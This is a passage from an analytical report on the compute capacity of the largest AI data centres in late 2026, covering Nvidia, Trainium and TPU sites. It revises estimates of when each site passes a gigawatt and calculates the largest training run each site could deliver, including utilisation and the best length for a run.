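| 1–6 | Ordinary and rented buildings | By January 2026 | 368 MW |
| 7–10 | Tents | By 31 August 2026 | 471 MW |
| 11–12 and 16–21 | Tents | 30 November 2026 (expected) | 676 MW |
| 13–15 | Rented from Vantage | January to July 2027 (expected) | 868 MW |
| 22–27 | Tents | July 2028 (expected) | 1,022 MW |

Some of Meta's nearby buildings don't count. Until April 2026, Epoch included five data centres that serve Meta's ordinary products, along with the first tent. It believed that Meta had refitted the five with 129,000 H100s. An industry expert familiar with the project told Epoch that those H100s were elsewhere and that the tent was not for AI. According to Epoch AI, removing these six buildings cut the site's planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. (It has since risen to 1.16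 million.)

The tents caused a larger error. In June, Epoch AI's list of record holders showed Prometheus as the largest AI data centre in the world from 28 May, with 760,000 H100-equivalents. The October version gives 419,000 for the same date. The tents looked structurally complete in spring, but the new gas plants next to them, which they depend on, weren't ready.

The correction is based on infrared drone video that the company RAAD filmed on 31 August. It showed hot air leaving the roofs of four of the six tents in the southern group. At the adjacent Socrates South gas plant, 139 MW of the 200 MW of turbine capacity was running. The use of two thirds of the tents and 69% of the turbine capacity is good evidence that the southern group was partly open. In the north, the tents were finished but the turbines were still idle on 8 September.

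Epoch's ranking now lists Prometheus at 676 MW, assuming that both plants were fully running by the end of November. Epoch takes this date from project documents, which differ, mentioning the third quarter, November and late 2026. Without confirmation, the firmer figure is 471 MW, or 536,000 H100-equivalents.

Cleanview reports that Williams, a Tulsa natural-gas company, is building and operating the two 200 MW Socrates plants for Meta under a ten-year contract. Other buildings on the campus use the grid, and Cleanview expects Meta to connect the tents to it when the contract ends. The last six tents have to wait for a third plant of up to 250 MW, which explains the gap between 2027 and 2028 in the timetable.

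### Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta

Fairwater Atlanta is in Fayetteville, south of Atlanta, so older lists call it Microsoft Fayetteville. The data-centre company QTS built it, and Microsoft is the tenant. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* says the site probably provides training capacity for OpenAI. Microsoft has disclosed that the site contains GB200s. A 230-kilovolt transmission line connects it to the grid.

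Construction at Fairwater Atlanta took longer than at Abilene or Colossus 2. Land clearing began in April 2023, and the first two buildings opened in October 2025, with 321 MW of IT power and 388,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch estimates that the other two opened on 14 June 2026 and doubled these figures. The latest high-resolution image, from a month earlier, still showed equipment on the ground around Building 4, so this date is also an inference. Two more buildings are going up on the campus, but Epoch doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them.

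Microsoft designed the Atlanta site as part of a network. When it announced the opening on 12 November 2025, it said it would link Atlanta with data centres elsewhere in the country so that the power available in one place would not limit its customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings Atlanta-based AI ‘super factory’ online* (2025). The most important of these data centres is the first Fairwater site, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. ETCentric's *Microsoft Introduces New Era of Connected AI Super Clusters* (2025) reported that the two sites were already connected.

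A dedicated optical network, which Microsoft calls the AI WAN, carries data between the sites. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes a system with separate layers for traffic within a rack, within a site and between sites. Microsoft assigns each phase of a job to hardware based on how much data the phase has to exchange and how much delay it can tolerate, so work that needs constant exchange between chips can stay in one building while work that needs less frequent exchange runs in another state.

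The two Fairwater sites were connected before the Wisconsin site had much AI capacity. In Epoch AI's June data, Wisconsin had none at the end of January 2026 and about 450,000 H100-equivalents from mid-April, so the sites could have shared a large run from spring 2026 at the earliest. Once Atlanta's last two buildings opened in June, the two sites together would have had more capacity than Abilene has now.

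### How the 2025 forecast turned out

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast the month each of five sites would reach a gigawatt of facility power. That corresponds to 714 MW of IT power if the ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.4, and 833 MW if it is 1.2. The table uses 1.2 for Amazon's New Carlisle, 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene, and both for the Microsoft and Meta sites, where either could apply.

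| Site | Forecast for 2026 | IT power needed | Outcome in Epoch's later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | 833 MW | Reached by late March |
| Colossus 2 | February | 714 MW | Reached between early April and mid-June |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March, borderline | 714–833 MW | Not reached; 636 MW since June |
| Prometheus | May | 714–833 MW | Not reached; 676 MW at the end of November |
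| Abilene | July | 714 MW | Reached in November, if Buildings 7 and 8 have opened |

(The date for New Carlisle comes from Epoch's June estimate of its computing capacity, converted at the site's present ratio of chips to power.)

Three of the five sites have probably passed a gigawatt, each about two to four months late. Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus have not. Fairwater Atlanta was borderline from the start. Its facility power is between 760 and 890 MW, and the usual error could account for the shortfall. Prometheus missed by more than the table indicates, because the estimate of 676 MW depends on the gas plants. It should pass a gigawatt in January 2027 at a ratio of 1.4, or in July at a ratio of 1.2.

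Epoch AI's method explains some of the errors. Epoch assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is visibly missing. Satellite images are good evidence for roofs and chillers, but poor evidence that racks are running, as at Abilene, or that a finished power plant is producing electricity, as at Prometheus. Companies also differ in whether they call a site operational when it first draws power or when its chips are online.

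The forecast was more accurate on computing capacity. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch's latest estimate is 1.475 million. The first premise of the argument for a return to the trend therefore holds for late 2026, with one site well above a gigawatt of IT power and another above a gigawatt of facility power.

Capacity at these sites grew so quickly that delays of a few months still matter for the training runs of 2026. The next table shows Epoch's latest estimate of that capacity for each date, in H100-equivalents.

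| Site | End of 2025 | 1 July 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 1,112,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Abilene | 255,000 | 509,000 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | 87,000 | 419,000 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 388,000 | 769,000 | 769,000 |
| All four | 1,008,000 | 2,809,000 | 4,033,000 |

Total capacity quadrupled in eleven months. A three-month training run that ended at the end of September 2026 would have started with the capacity in the middle column, which at Abilene was half of what OpenAI has there now. A run that started at the beginning of the year would have had about a quarter of the present capacity at Abilene and less than a fifth at Colossus 2. Only runs that start in late 2026 can use these sites at their current size from the first day, and their models would normally appear in 2027.

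## The sites built on Trainium and TPU chips

Amazon designs its own AI chips, called Trainium, and Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Amazon built the New Carlisle site in Indiana around Trainium, while Google has spread its TPUs across many medium-sized campuses. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic uses both kinds of chip for Claude.

### Why cloud companies make their own chips

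The main reason to use these chips is cost. A company that designs its own chip and has it manufactured avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin and depends less on Nvidia's supply. According to May, in *AWS*, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), advertised up to 40% better price-performance for its Trainium2 servers at launch than for its GPU-based P5 servers. In Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services*, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, also gave price-performance as the reason for Anthropic's large TPU order.

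Both statements come from sellers, but an outside comparison is consistent with them. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* puts the cost of generating a million tokens at $0.181 on Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU. That is 18% less than on Nvidia's B200 ($0.222) and 34% less than on its B300 ($0.276). The test covers running a finished model at one speed, so the saving in training could be different.

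Amazon still buys from Nvidia on a large scale. AWS plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026). Trainium has also taken time to catch up. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes "impressive momentum" in Amazon's chips, but the analysts' firm had earlier nicknamed Trainium3 "the Amazon Basics TPU", after Amazon's budget house brand.

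### Speed, memory and fast links

The specifications below come from AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture* and *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture*, and from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. The table also includes one GB200 package for comparison. The last row is the speed of one chip multiplied by the number of chips in a group connected by fast links.

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Ironwood | Nvidia GB200 |
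|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, FLOP/s | 1.30e15 | 2.52e15 | 4.61e15 | 5.0e15 |
| 16-bit speed, FLOP/s | 0.67e15 | 0.67e15 | 2.31e15 | 2.5e15 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.66 | 1.27 | 2.33 | 2.53 |
| Memory per chip | 96 GB | 144 GB | 192 GB | 186 GB |
| Chips joined by fast links | 64 | up to 144 | up to 9,216 | 72 |
| H100-equivalents per group | 42 | 183 | 21,500 | 182 |

Ironwood is nearly as fast as a GB200 package, while a Trainium2 chip is about a quarter as fast. Amazon makes up for its slower chips by using more of them. A full group of 144 Trainium3 chips matches a GB300 rack in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*.

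Trainium3 runs at twice Trainium2's speed in 8-bit arithmetic but at the same speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A developer that still trains in 16 bits therefore gains no speed per chip from the upgrade.

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, not memory, which is Trainium2's strength. Trainium2 has about 146 GB of memory per H100-equivalent, twice the GB200's roughly 73 GB. Memory often limits text generation more than arithmetic does, so Trainium2 may be more useful for generating the long attempts in reinforcement learning than its H100-equivalents suggest.

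Google's pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips is much larger than Nvidia's rack of 72, but its chips are less directly connected. Google wires the chips into cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 and uses optical switches to join up to 144 cubes. Each chip has direct links to six neighbours, so data for a distant chip passes through others on the way. In an Nvidia rack or a Trainium3 group, switches connect every chip with every other. The pod is still useful for training because developers can arrange much of the work so that neighbouring chips exchange the most data.

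Amazon's next chip, Trainium4, should arrive in the second half of 2027, too late for the training runs of 2026 and most of those of 2027. Up to 1,152 chips will fit in a group. At its annual conference in December 2026, AWS promised ten times the computing performance of Trainium3 and five times the memory bandwidth, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). A year earlier, its targets were six times and four times. If AWS means 4-bit arithmetic, in which Trainium3 is no faster than in 8-bit, the gain for 8-bit training could be well below tenfold. AWS bases the design on its view that pretraining compute has grown more than fourfold a year.

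### Project Rainier and New Carlisle

Project Rainier is the set of Trainium data centres that AWS built for Anthropic. The largest is in New Carlisle, where workers began clearing farmland in February 2024. Construction started that September, and seven of 30 planned buildings were running seven months later, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the opening of those seven buildings slightly later and tracks the site's growth in four steps.

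| From | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW | 300,000 |
| 23 December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW | 471,000 |
| 23 March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW | 686,000 |
| 19 October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |

According to Epoch AI's list of record holders, each of the first three steps made New Carlisle the largest AI data centre by computing capacity. It has since fallen to third by that measure, behind Colossus 2 and Abilene. New Carlisle has 26% more IT power than Abilene but 20% less computing capacity, because Trainium2 does less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newer chips.

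The conversion from Trainium2 chips to H100-equivalents uses the 8-bit speeds of the two chips:

1,000,000 × 1.299e15 ÷ 1.979e15 ≈ 656,000.

A million Trainium2 chips are therefore equivalent to about 656,000 H100s. At that rate, Epoch AI's estimate of 686,000 H100 equivalents for the first sixteen buildings corresponds to 1.05 million chips, and its estimate of 300,000 for the first seven corresponds to 457,000 chips. The smaller figure fits what the AWS chief executive said in October 2025, that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana.

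Company statements about the whole of Project Rainier, which covers three states, allow another check. On 29 October 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Claude was already running on a million Trainium2 chips. Digital Watch's *Trainium2 power surges as AWS’s Project Rainier enters service for Anthropic* says Anthropic planned to use more than a million by the end of the year. Epoch's estimates fit the plan better, since they put New Carlisle and the older of two Amazon sites in Mississippi at the equivalent of about 780,000 Trainium2 chips combined in October and 1.04 million at the end of December.

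Epoch AI's estimates for the two newest buildings at New Carlisle are the least certain. It estimated their opening date from when the roofs were finished, adding months for missing cooling units and commissioning. It also gives them more computing capacity per megawatt than the first sixteen buildings, at almost the same ratio it uses for the Trainium3 buildings planned for 2028. Epoch therefore seems to assume that they contain Trainium3, although it names only Trainium2 in its description of the site. If they do, the two buildings add 132,000 H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic but provide roughly a quarter less 16-bit computing capacity per megawatt than the older ones.

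DataCenterNews reports that the finished campus will draw 2.2 GW. This is close to Epoch's projection for 2028 of 1,925 MW of IT power, or about 2.3 GW of facility power at the ratio of 1.2 that Epoch usually uses for Amazon.

#### Amazon's sites in Mississippi

Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* and *Amazon Ridgeland*, both from July 2026, describe two smaller Trainium2 sites. Madison has 214,000 H100-equivalents and 284 MW of IT power, and Ridgeland has 171,000 and 228 MW. Both are probably part of Project Rainier, but Epoch marks Anthropic's use of them as speculative. Together with New Carlisle, they have 1.2 million H100-equivalents and about 1.55 GW of IT power.

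Anthropic and Amazon extended their partnership in April 2026, with Anthropic committing more than $100 billion over ten years and securing up to 5 GW of capacity, including nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's estimates account for 639 MW of that nearly 1 GW, since New Carlisle gained 411 MW of IT power during 2026 and Ridgeland opened with 228 MW. The rest may be late or at sites missing from Epoch's database, which Epoch estimates covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. Delays are possible; in June, Epoch expected Madison to more than double by September 2026, but a month later it expected that expansion in early 2028.

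### Anthropic's TPU agreements

In October 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would get access to up to one million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. The companies valued the expansion at tens of billions of dollars. In April 2026, Google Cloud (2026) announced a further expansion of multiple gigawatts, starting in 2027. Anthropic will get part of that capacity as a cloud service and part as Google-built TPUs supplied through the chip company Broadcom.

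The computing capacity Anthropic gets from the 2025 agreement depends on which TPUs it receives. One million Ironwood chips would equal 2.3 million H100s, more than twice the capacity of Abilene, while one million chips of the previous generation, Trillium, would equal only 460,000. Estimating from power narrows the range. Epoch's estimates for Google buildings with recent TPUs imply about 1.4 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power, somewhat more than for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If "well over a gigawatt" refers to IT power, Anthropic should have at least 1.4 million H100-equivalents of TPUs once Google has delivered them all.

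Outsiders can't yet confirm that delivery. Apart from Amazon's sites and the two Colossus sites, Epoch AI's June data list Anthropic as a user of only one data centre, Lake Mariner, which the cloud company Fluidstack runs. Anthropic shares it with the Emirati company G42, and Epoch expected it to reach 270,000 H100-equivalents by the end of October. Even if the whole site used TPUs for Anthropic, it would account for only about a fifth of a gigawatt. Much of the remainder may be on Google's own campuses, where Epoch usually lists Google DeepMind as the possible user. If so, adding the capacity in Anthropic's contract to the capacity of those campuses would count some chips twice.

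### Google's groups of campuses

Google has no single site as large as New Carlisle, although it is building one called Goodnight. Most of its known TPU capacity is in groups of neighboring campuses. Epoch AI's *Google Columbus*, *Google New Albany* and *Google Lancaster* cover the group in Ohio, and its *Google Omaha*, *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, *Google Papillion* and *Google Lincoln* cover the group on the Nebraska-Iowa border.

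| Campus | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Columbus | 303 MW | 332,000 |
| New Albany | 333 MW | 324,000 |
| Lancaster | 137 MW | 130,000 |
| **Ohio group** | **773 MW** | **786,000** |
| Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 |
| Council Bluffs (East) | 237 MW | 339,000 |
| Papillion | 237 MW | 101,000 |
| Lincoln | 141 MW | 198,000 |
| **Nebraska–Iowa group** | **852 MW** | **837,000** |

Each group has about as much computing capacity as New Carlisle. Papillion and Council Bluffs have the same estimated power, but Papillion has less than a third of the computing capacity because its TPUs are older. Google could therefore triple the capacity of a campus like Papillion by replacing the chips, without a larger grid connection, if the cooling and power equipment can handle the new ones.

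With this layout, each campus needs a connection of a few hundred megawatts, which a local grid can supply more easily than a gigawatt. Google can also extend campuses it already runs. But the campuses in a group are spread out, so the group can act like one giant site only for runs that tolerate slower links between them. In the western group, three campuses are about 15 miles apart, and Lincoln is about 50 miles away, according to SemiAnalysis.

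A group's rank depends heavily on whether its campuses are counted as one site. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes a SemiAnalysis ranking that combines linked campuses into "AI supercomputers" and puts Google's Omaha and Columbus groups in the top two places. Epoch lists each campus separately, so none of the seven campuses comes near the top of its ranking.

SemiAnalysis forecast in 2024 that the Ohio group would reach a gigawatt by the end of 2025 and the western group by 2026. At a ratio of 1.2, Epoch's latest figures give about 930 MW of facility power in Ohio and 1,020 MW in Nebraska and Iowa. The western forecast was about right, and the Ohio forecast was at least nine months too early.

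Google's largest single campus by computing capacity is in Pryor, Oklahoma, outside both groups. Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* lists it at 637,000 H100-equivalents and 368 MW. Nearly all of that capacity is in a converted warehouse, where a drone filmed cooling fans spinning on 8 September 2026.

### What these chips have trained

In October 2025, Anthropic said it already trained and served Claude on TPUs, TechInformed reported. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude" and that AWS remained its primary training provider. It also said that Project Rainier offered more than five times the computing power used for earlier Claude models, according to Digital Watch.

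Google's software is part of the evidence about how Gemini is trained. Google Cloud sells access to Pathways, a Google DeepMind program that distributes work over many chips, and describes it as the system behind Google's own large-scale training. Pathways can shrink a training job when chips fail and enlarge it again when they recover. Google would hardly need this feature unless its training runs used very many chips for a long time.

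These statements are good evidence that both kinds of chip can train frontier models, but much weaker evidence about the size of any run. Anthropic's phrase "train and serve" covers two uses, so it would fit a million chips used mostly to answer customers' questions just as well as a million used mostly for training.

### Software and moving between chips

Most AI developers write for Nvidia's chips, so Amazon and Google have to offer them a way to move their code. In *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers*, AWS promises that models written in PyTorch, the most common AI programming framework, will train on Trainium "without changing a single line of code". It also offers engineers deeper access to the chip so that they can write their own kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation. Getting a model to run at full speed is a separate task from getting it to run, and it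 is worth months of engineers' time when a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Ironwood needs similar work. Google Cloud lists models that it has already tuned for the chip and that run unchanged. Developers of other models may have to write kernels that fit the chip's small internal memory. JAX, Google's framework, also treats each Ironwood chip as two devices with 96 GB each, because its two halves have separate memory. A company such as Anthropic can afford to hire people for this work, but a smaller developer may spend less overall by paying more for Nvidia chips.

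Moving a run from one type of chip to another is harder than starting on a new type. A large model has to be divided among many chips, and the best division depends on the chips' memory and the links between them. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameters and the records needed to adjust them. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 TB, not counting working data. Holding that much takes at least three groups of Trainium2 chips or two GB200 racks, but less than 1% of the memory in an Ironwood pod. A developer who moves the model has to divide it again and retune how the chips exchange data.

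Ironwood has no built-in 4-bit arithmetic, according to SemiAnalysis, so a run that gains speed from 4-bit operations on Nvidia chips would lose that gain on Ironwood. Even in the same number format, different chips can round results slightly differently, so developers have to check that the model still learns as expected.

Anthropic can use its Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs all at once by giving each type its own work, though they don't simply combine into one giant training system. One type might pretrain a model while another generates attempts for reinforcement learning or serves customers. Anthropic describes its workloads as spread across a range of chips.

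### The uncertainty of outside estimates

Estimates for these sites rest on less evidence than those for Abilene or Colossus 2. New Carlisle has no large outdoor cooling equipment to measure from above. The cooling towers at Google's sites are visible, but Google rarely discloses which chips are inside, so Epoch AI infers them.

Epoch AI's revisions show how much this matters. In June 2026, it estimated that New Albany had 210,000 H100-equivalents, and by September it had raised that to 324,000 for the same four buildings. For Pryor, the July projection was 763,000, according to the earlier version of *Google Pryor (North)*, and the September estimate was 637,000, although the power had stayed at 368 MW.

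Epoch's estimate for Pryor also seems inconsistent with the chips it lists there, TPU v5p and v5e. By Google's specifications, a v5p equals 0.23 H100s, so the second building would need 2.6 million of them to reach the estimate. Its 315 MW would then provide 120 watts per chip, including servers and network, compared with about 870 watts for each Trainium2 chip at New Carlisle. Epoch must therefore have assumed much newer chips for the second building, and the listed ones are probably in the older building.

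The estimate for a single campus could therefore well be off by 50%, and the totals for Google's groups should have wider margins of error than the usual factor of 1.4 for power. The estimates could be too high or too low, since Epoch has raised some and lowered others.

### What a count of Nvidia chips leaves out

Even allowing for wide margins of error, the Trainium and TPU sites have a large share of the capacity. Amazon's three sites have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and Google's two groups and Pryor have about 2.3 million. Together that is 3.5 million, compared with 4.0 million at the four large Nvidia sites. Counting only Nvidia chips at these places would miss 46% of the capacity.

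Counting only Nvidia chips understates some developers' compute far more than others'. OpenAI's known sites use mostly Nvidia chips, so the count measures its compute fairly well. But it would leave out most of the compute Google has for Gemini. For Anthropic, it would include the rented capacity at the Colossus sites but leave out Project Rainier and the TPUs. Counting all chips equally would instead overstate the compute at Trainium2 sites, because a million Trainium2 chips do only as much 8-bit arithmetic as about 260,000 GB200 packages.

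The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the worldwide total had passed 15 million H100 equivalents, counting chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei as well as Nvidia. This total also needs care, because the companies often don't publish exact sales figures and Epoch had to rely partly on financial reports and analysts' estimates.

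## How large a run one site could deliver

The calculations below apply the hardware formula (chips × peak speed × utilisation × time) to whole sites. They count 16-bit operations, so training in 8-bit arithmetic could roughly double the results.

### A site of one million H100-equivalents

A million H100-equivalents is about the present size of Abilene. For a run of 90 days at a utilisation of 40%, the calculation is:

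- Peak speed: 1e6 × 9.9e14 = 9.9e20 FLOP/s.
- Speed at 40% utilisation: 4.0e20 FLOP/s.
- Duration: 90 × 86,400 = 7.8e6 seconds.
- Total: 4.0e20 × 7.8e6 = 3.1e27 FLOP.

This is about 150 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, six times its estimate for Grok 4 and three times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. It is less than the 4e27 to 5e27 FLOP needed to stay on the 4–5x trend at the end of 2026, which the site would reach after 117 to 146 days.

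| Utilisation | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3e27 | 4.6e27 | 6.9e27 |
| 40% | 3.1e27 | 6.2e27 | 9.2e27 |
| 50% | 3.8e27 | 7.7e27 | 1.2e28 |

Duration affects a run's total compute the most. Extending a run from three months to nine triples the total, while raising utilisation from 30% to 50% adds two thirds. Uncertainty about the size of the site matters about as much as utilisation. Epoch AI expects its capacity estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time. A site listed at one million H100-equivalents could easily have 770,000 or 1.3 million, so a 90-day run at 40% utilisation would deliver 2.4e27 or 4.0e27 FLOP.

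### Utilisation in practice

To measure utilisation, developers multiply the tokens a cluster processes per second by the operations each token needs, and divide by the cluster's peak speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% in training and explains why this is difficult on large clusters. Exchanging results between chips takes 10–15% of the time even with 64 GPUs. If developers split a model's layers among four groups of chips, the groups have to wait for work from each other, which takes another 15–25%. On a cluster of 512 GPUs, assigning servers to a job at random can make it two to three times slower, because the data has to cross congested parts of the network.

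GPUs running Nvidia's own training software reached close to 40% of their 16-bit peak speed. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the speeds that different GPUs reached when training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model. The last column shows those speeds divided by each chip's 16-bit peak. For the newer GPUs, that peak is the 2.5e15 FLOP/s used in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026).

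| GPU | Speed achieved, FLOP/s | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.68e14 | 37% |
| GB200 | 1.05e15 | 42% |
| GB300 | 1.23e15 | 49% |

These percentages overstate efficiency for two reasons. The tests forced the model to spread its work evenly over its parts, which doesn't happen by itself in a real run. The H100 test also used 8-bit arithmetic, but its percentage is measured against the chip's 16-bit peak, which is half as high. Against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was only 19%. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* points out that with 4-bit arithmetic, utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak can even exceed 100%.

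Reflection AI, which rents GB300s at Colossus 2, achieved much lower utilisation in a real run. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a steady utilisation of 21% on 6,144 B300 GPUs, and an average of 18% over 21.9 days. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters per token, so the chips must store and move many parameters for relatively little arithmetic. But DeepSeek-V3 has the same kind of design, so this can't be the whole explanation. At 18%, a site of one million H100-equivalents would deliver only 1.4e27 FLOP in 90 days.

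Hardware failures reduce the total further. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a pretraining run on 32,000 GPUs that spent 95–97% of its time training. The run had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about nine a day if each server held eight GPUs, the usual number for H100s. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. At the same rate per GPU, a run on all 403,000 GPUs at Abilene would have an interruption about every twelve minutes.

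One broken part can stop an entire job. *MCCL* (2026), which describes software for communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that if network links last five years on average, the first link in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably fail within half an hour. Some faults only slow the network, and slowdowns caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average. A run across a whole site is therefore practical only if most of the chips can keep working while others restart.

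Nobody has published the utilisation of a run on several hundred thousand GPUs. For such a run in 16-bit arithmetic, 40% is probably somewhat optimistic, and 50% would be exceptional.

### The four largest sites

The next table applies the same assumptions, 90 days at 40%, to the latest capacities in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. The run sizes and percentages are this report's own calculations, not Epoch's or the companies'. The last two columns compare each run with the trend, which reaches 4e27 to 5e27 FLOP at the end of 2026 and 1.5e28 to 2.5e28 at the end of 2027.

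| Site | H100-equivalents | 16-bit peak, FLOP/s | 90-day run, FLOP | Share of end-2026 trend | Share of end-2027 trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1.46e21 | 4.5e27 | 91–113% | 18–30% |
| Abilene | 1,019,000 | 1.01e21 | 3.1e27 | 63–78% | 13–21% |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 0.77e21 | 2.4e27 | 48–60% | 10–16% |
| Prometheus | 770,000 | 0.76e21 | 2.4e27 | 47–59% | 9–16% |

(New Carlisle's 16-bit peak is about 5% lower than its H100-equivalents would suggest, assuming that its two newest buildings contain Trainium3 chips.)

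Only Colossus 2 reaches the trend for the end of 2026, and no site could deliver a third of the compute required a year later. These results are upper limits, calculated as if a single run used every chip at the site for the full 90 days. Epoch AI notes that companies can divide a data centre among several users and run many jobs there at once. SpaceXAI, for example, shares Colossus 2 with at least three other companies.

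The comparison with 2026 is also generous about timing. A 90-day run that ends on 31 December has to start at the beginning of October, when all four sites were smaller. With the chips Epoch AI counted then, the same calculation gives:

- Colossus 2: 3.4e27 FLOP.
- Abilene: 2.4e27 FLOP.
- New Carlisle: 2.2e27 FLOP.
- Prometheus: 1.6e27 FLOP.

None of these reaches 4e27. The figures for Abilene and Prometheus are conservative because they exclude buildings that nobody has confirmed are running. If a developer added new chips during the run, the total would fall between the two sets of figures.

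A run that began on 1 December with all the present chips would finish at the end of February 2027. By then the trend line will have risen to between 5.0e27 and 6.5e27 FLOP, roughly 10% to 45% more than Colossus 2 could deliver. The trend will rise further during the time developers need to test the model before release.

### A check against Epoch's GPT-4 comparison

In December 2025, Lee calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. Lee counted 16-bit operations to match the way OpenAI had trained GPT-4, so the figure is a useful check on the method used here. Epoch AI now puts the site's capacity at that time at 388,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, the calculation for one month is:

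- Speed: 388,000 × 9.9e14 × 0.4 = 1.5e20 FLOP/s.
- Total in 30.4 days: 4.0e26 FLOP.
- Divided by 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4: 19 runs.

Lee's figure of 23 runs a month is a fifth higher. To reach it, the site would need a utilisation of 48%, or about 464,000 H100-equivalents at 40%. Lee describes the method only briefly and doesn't mention utilisation, so the most likely explanation is that Lee assumed a higher utilisation. Epoch may also have had a higher estimate of the site's capacity at the time. GPT-4's own utilisation of about one third can't explain the gap, because it would lower the result to 16 runs.

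The two calculations differ by a fifth, which is less than the usual error in the capacity estimates, so they agree reasonably well. Colossus 2 now has nearly four times the capacity that Fairwater Atlanta had in December 2025, enough for 73 GPT-4-sized training runs a month at 40% utilisation.

### Why developers don't simply train for longer

Any of these sites could reach the training compute that the trend projects for the end of 2027 if a run lasted long enough. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 would need 10 to 16 months with its present chips, and Abilene would need 14 to 24. But a competitor who starts later can use better chips and training methods, and may finish at the same time with a better model.

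Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this argument into a formula. They imagine a developer who has to finish a model by a fixed date and must decide when to buy chips and start. Starting early gives the run more time, and starting late gives it better hardware for the same money. If hardware improves at a steady rate g, a run of length L that ends on the deadline delivers an amount of compute proportional to

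L × e^(−gL).

L is the extra time, and the exponential term is the penalty for buying older hardware. The product is largest when L = 1/g, so faster progress makes the best run shorter. Better training methods and growing budgets are also reasons to wait, and their rates add to g.

| What improves while the developer waits | g per year | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
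| Hardware and methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, methods and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

A developer who can add chips during a run doesn't need to wait for a larger budget, because new money can go into the run as it arrives. If only hardware and budgets improve, the best run length then returns to 3.6 years. If training methods improve as well, it falls to 10.2 months, according to a calculation Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026. The run should be shorter in this case because the developer largely fixes the methods at the start, so even chips bought later have to use old ones.

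Epoch AI later updated the rates for hardware and methods. It estimates that each year, better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three, and hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35. These correspond to rates of 1.10 and 0.30, so g is 1.40 and the best length is 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The formula also shows how much a developer loses by choosing a different length. With the updated rates, the benefit compared with an 8.6-month run is:

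- 3 months: 67%.
- 6 months: 94%.
- 12 months: 94%.
- 18 months: 70%.

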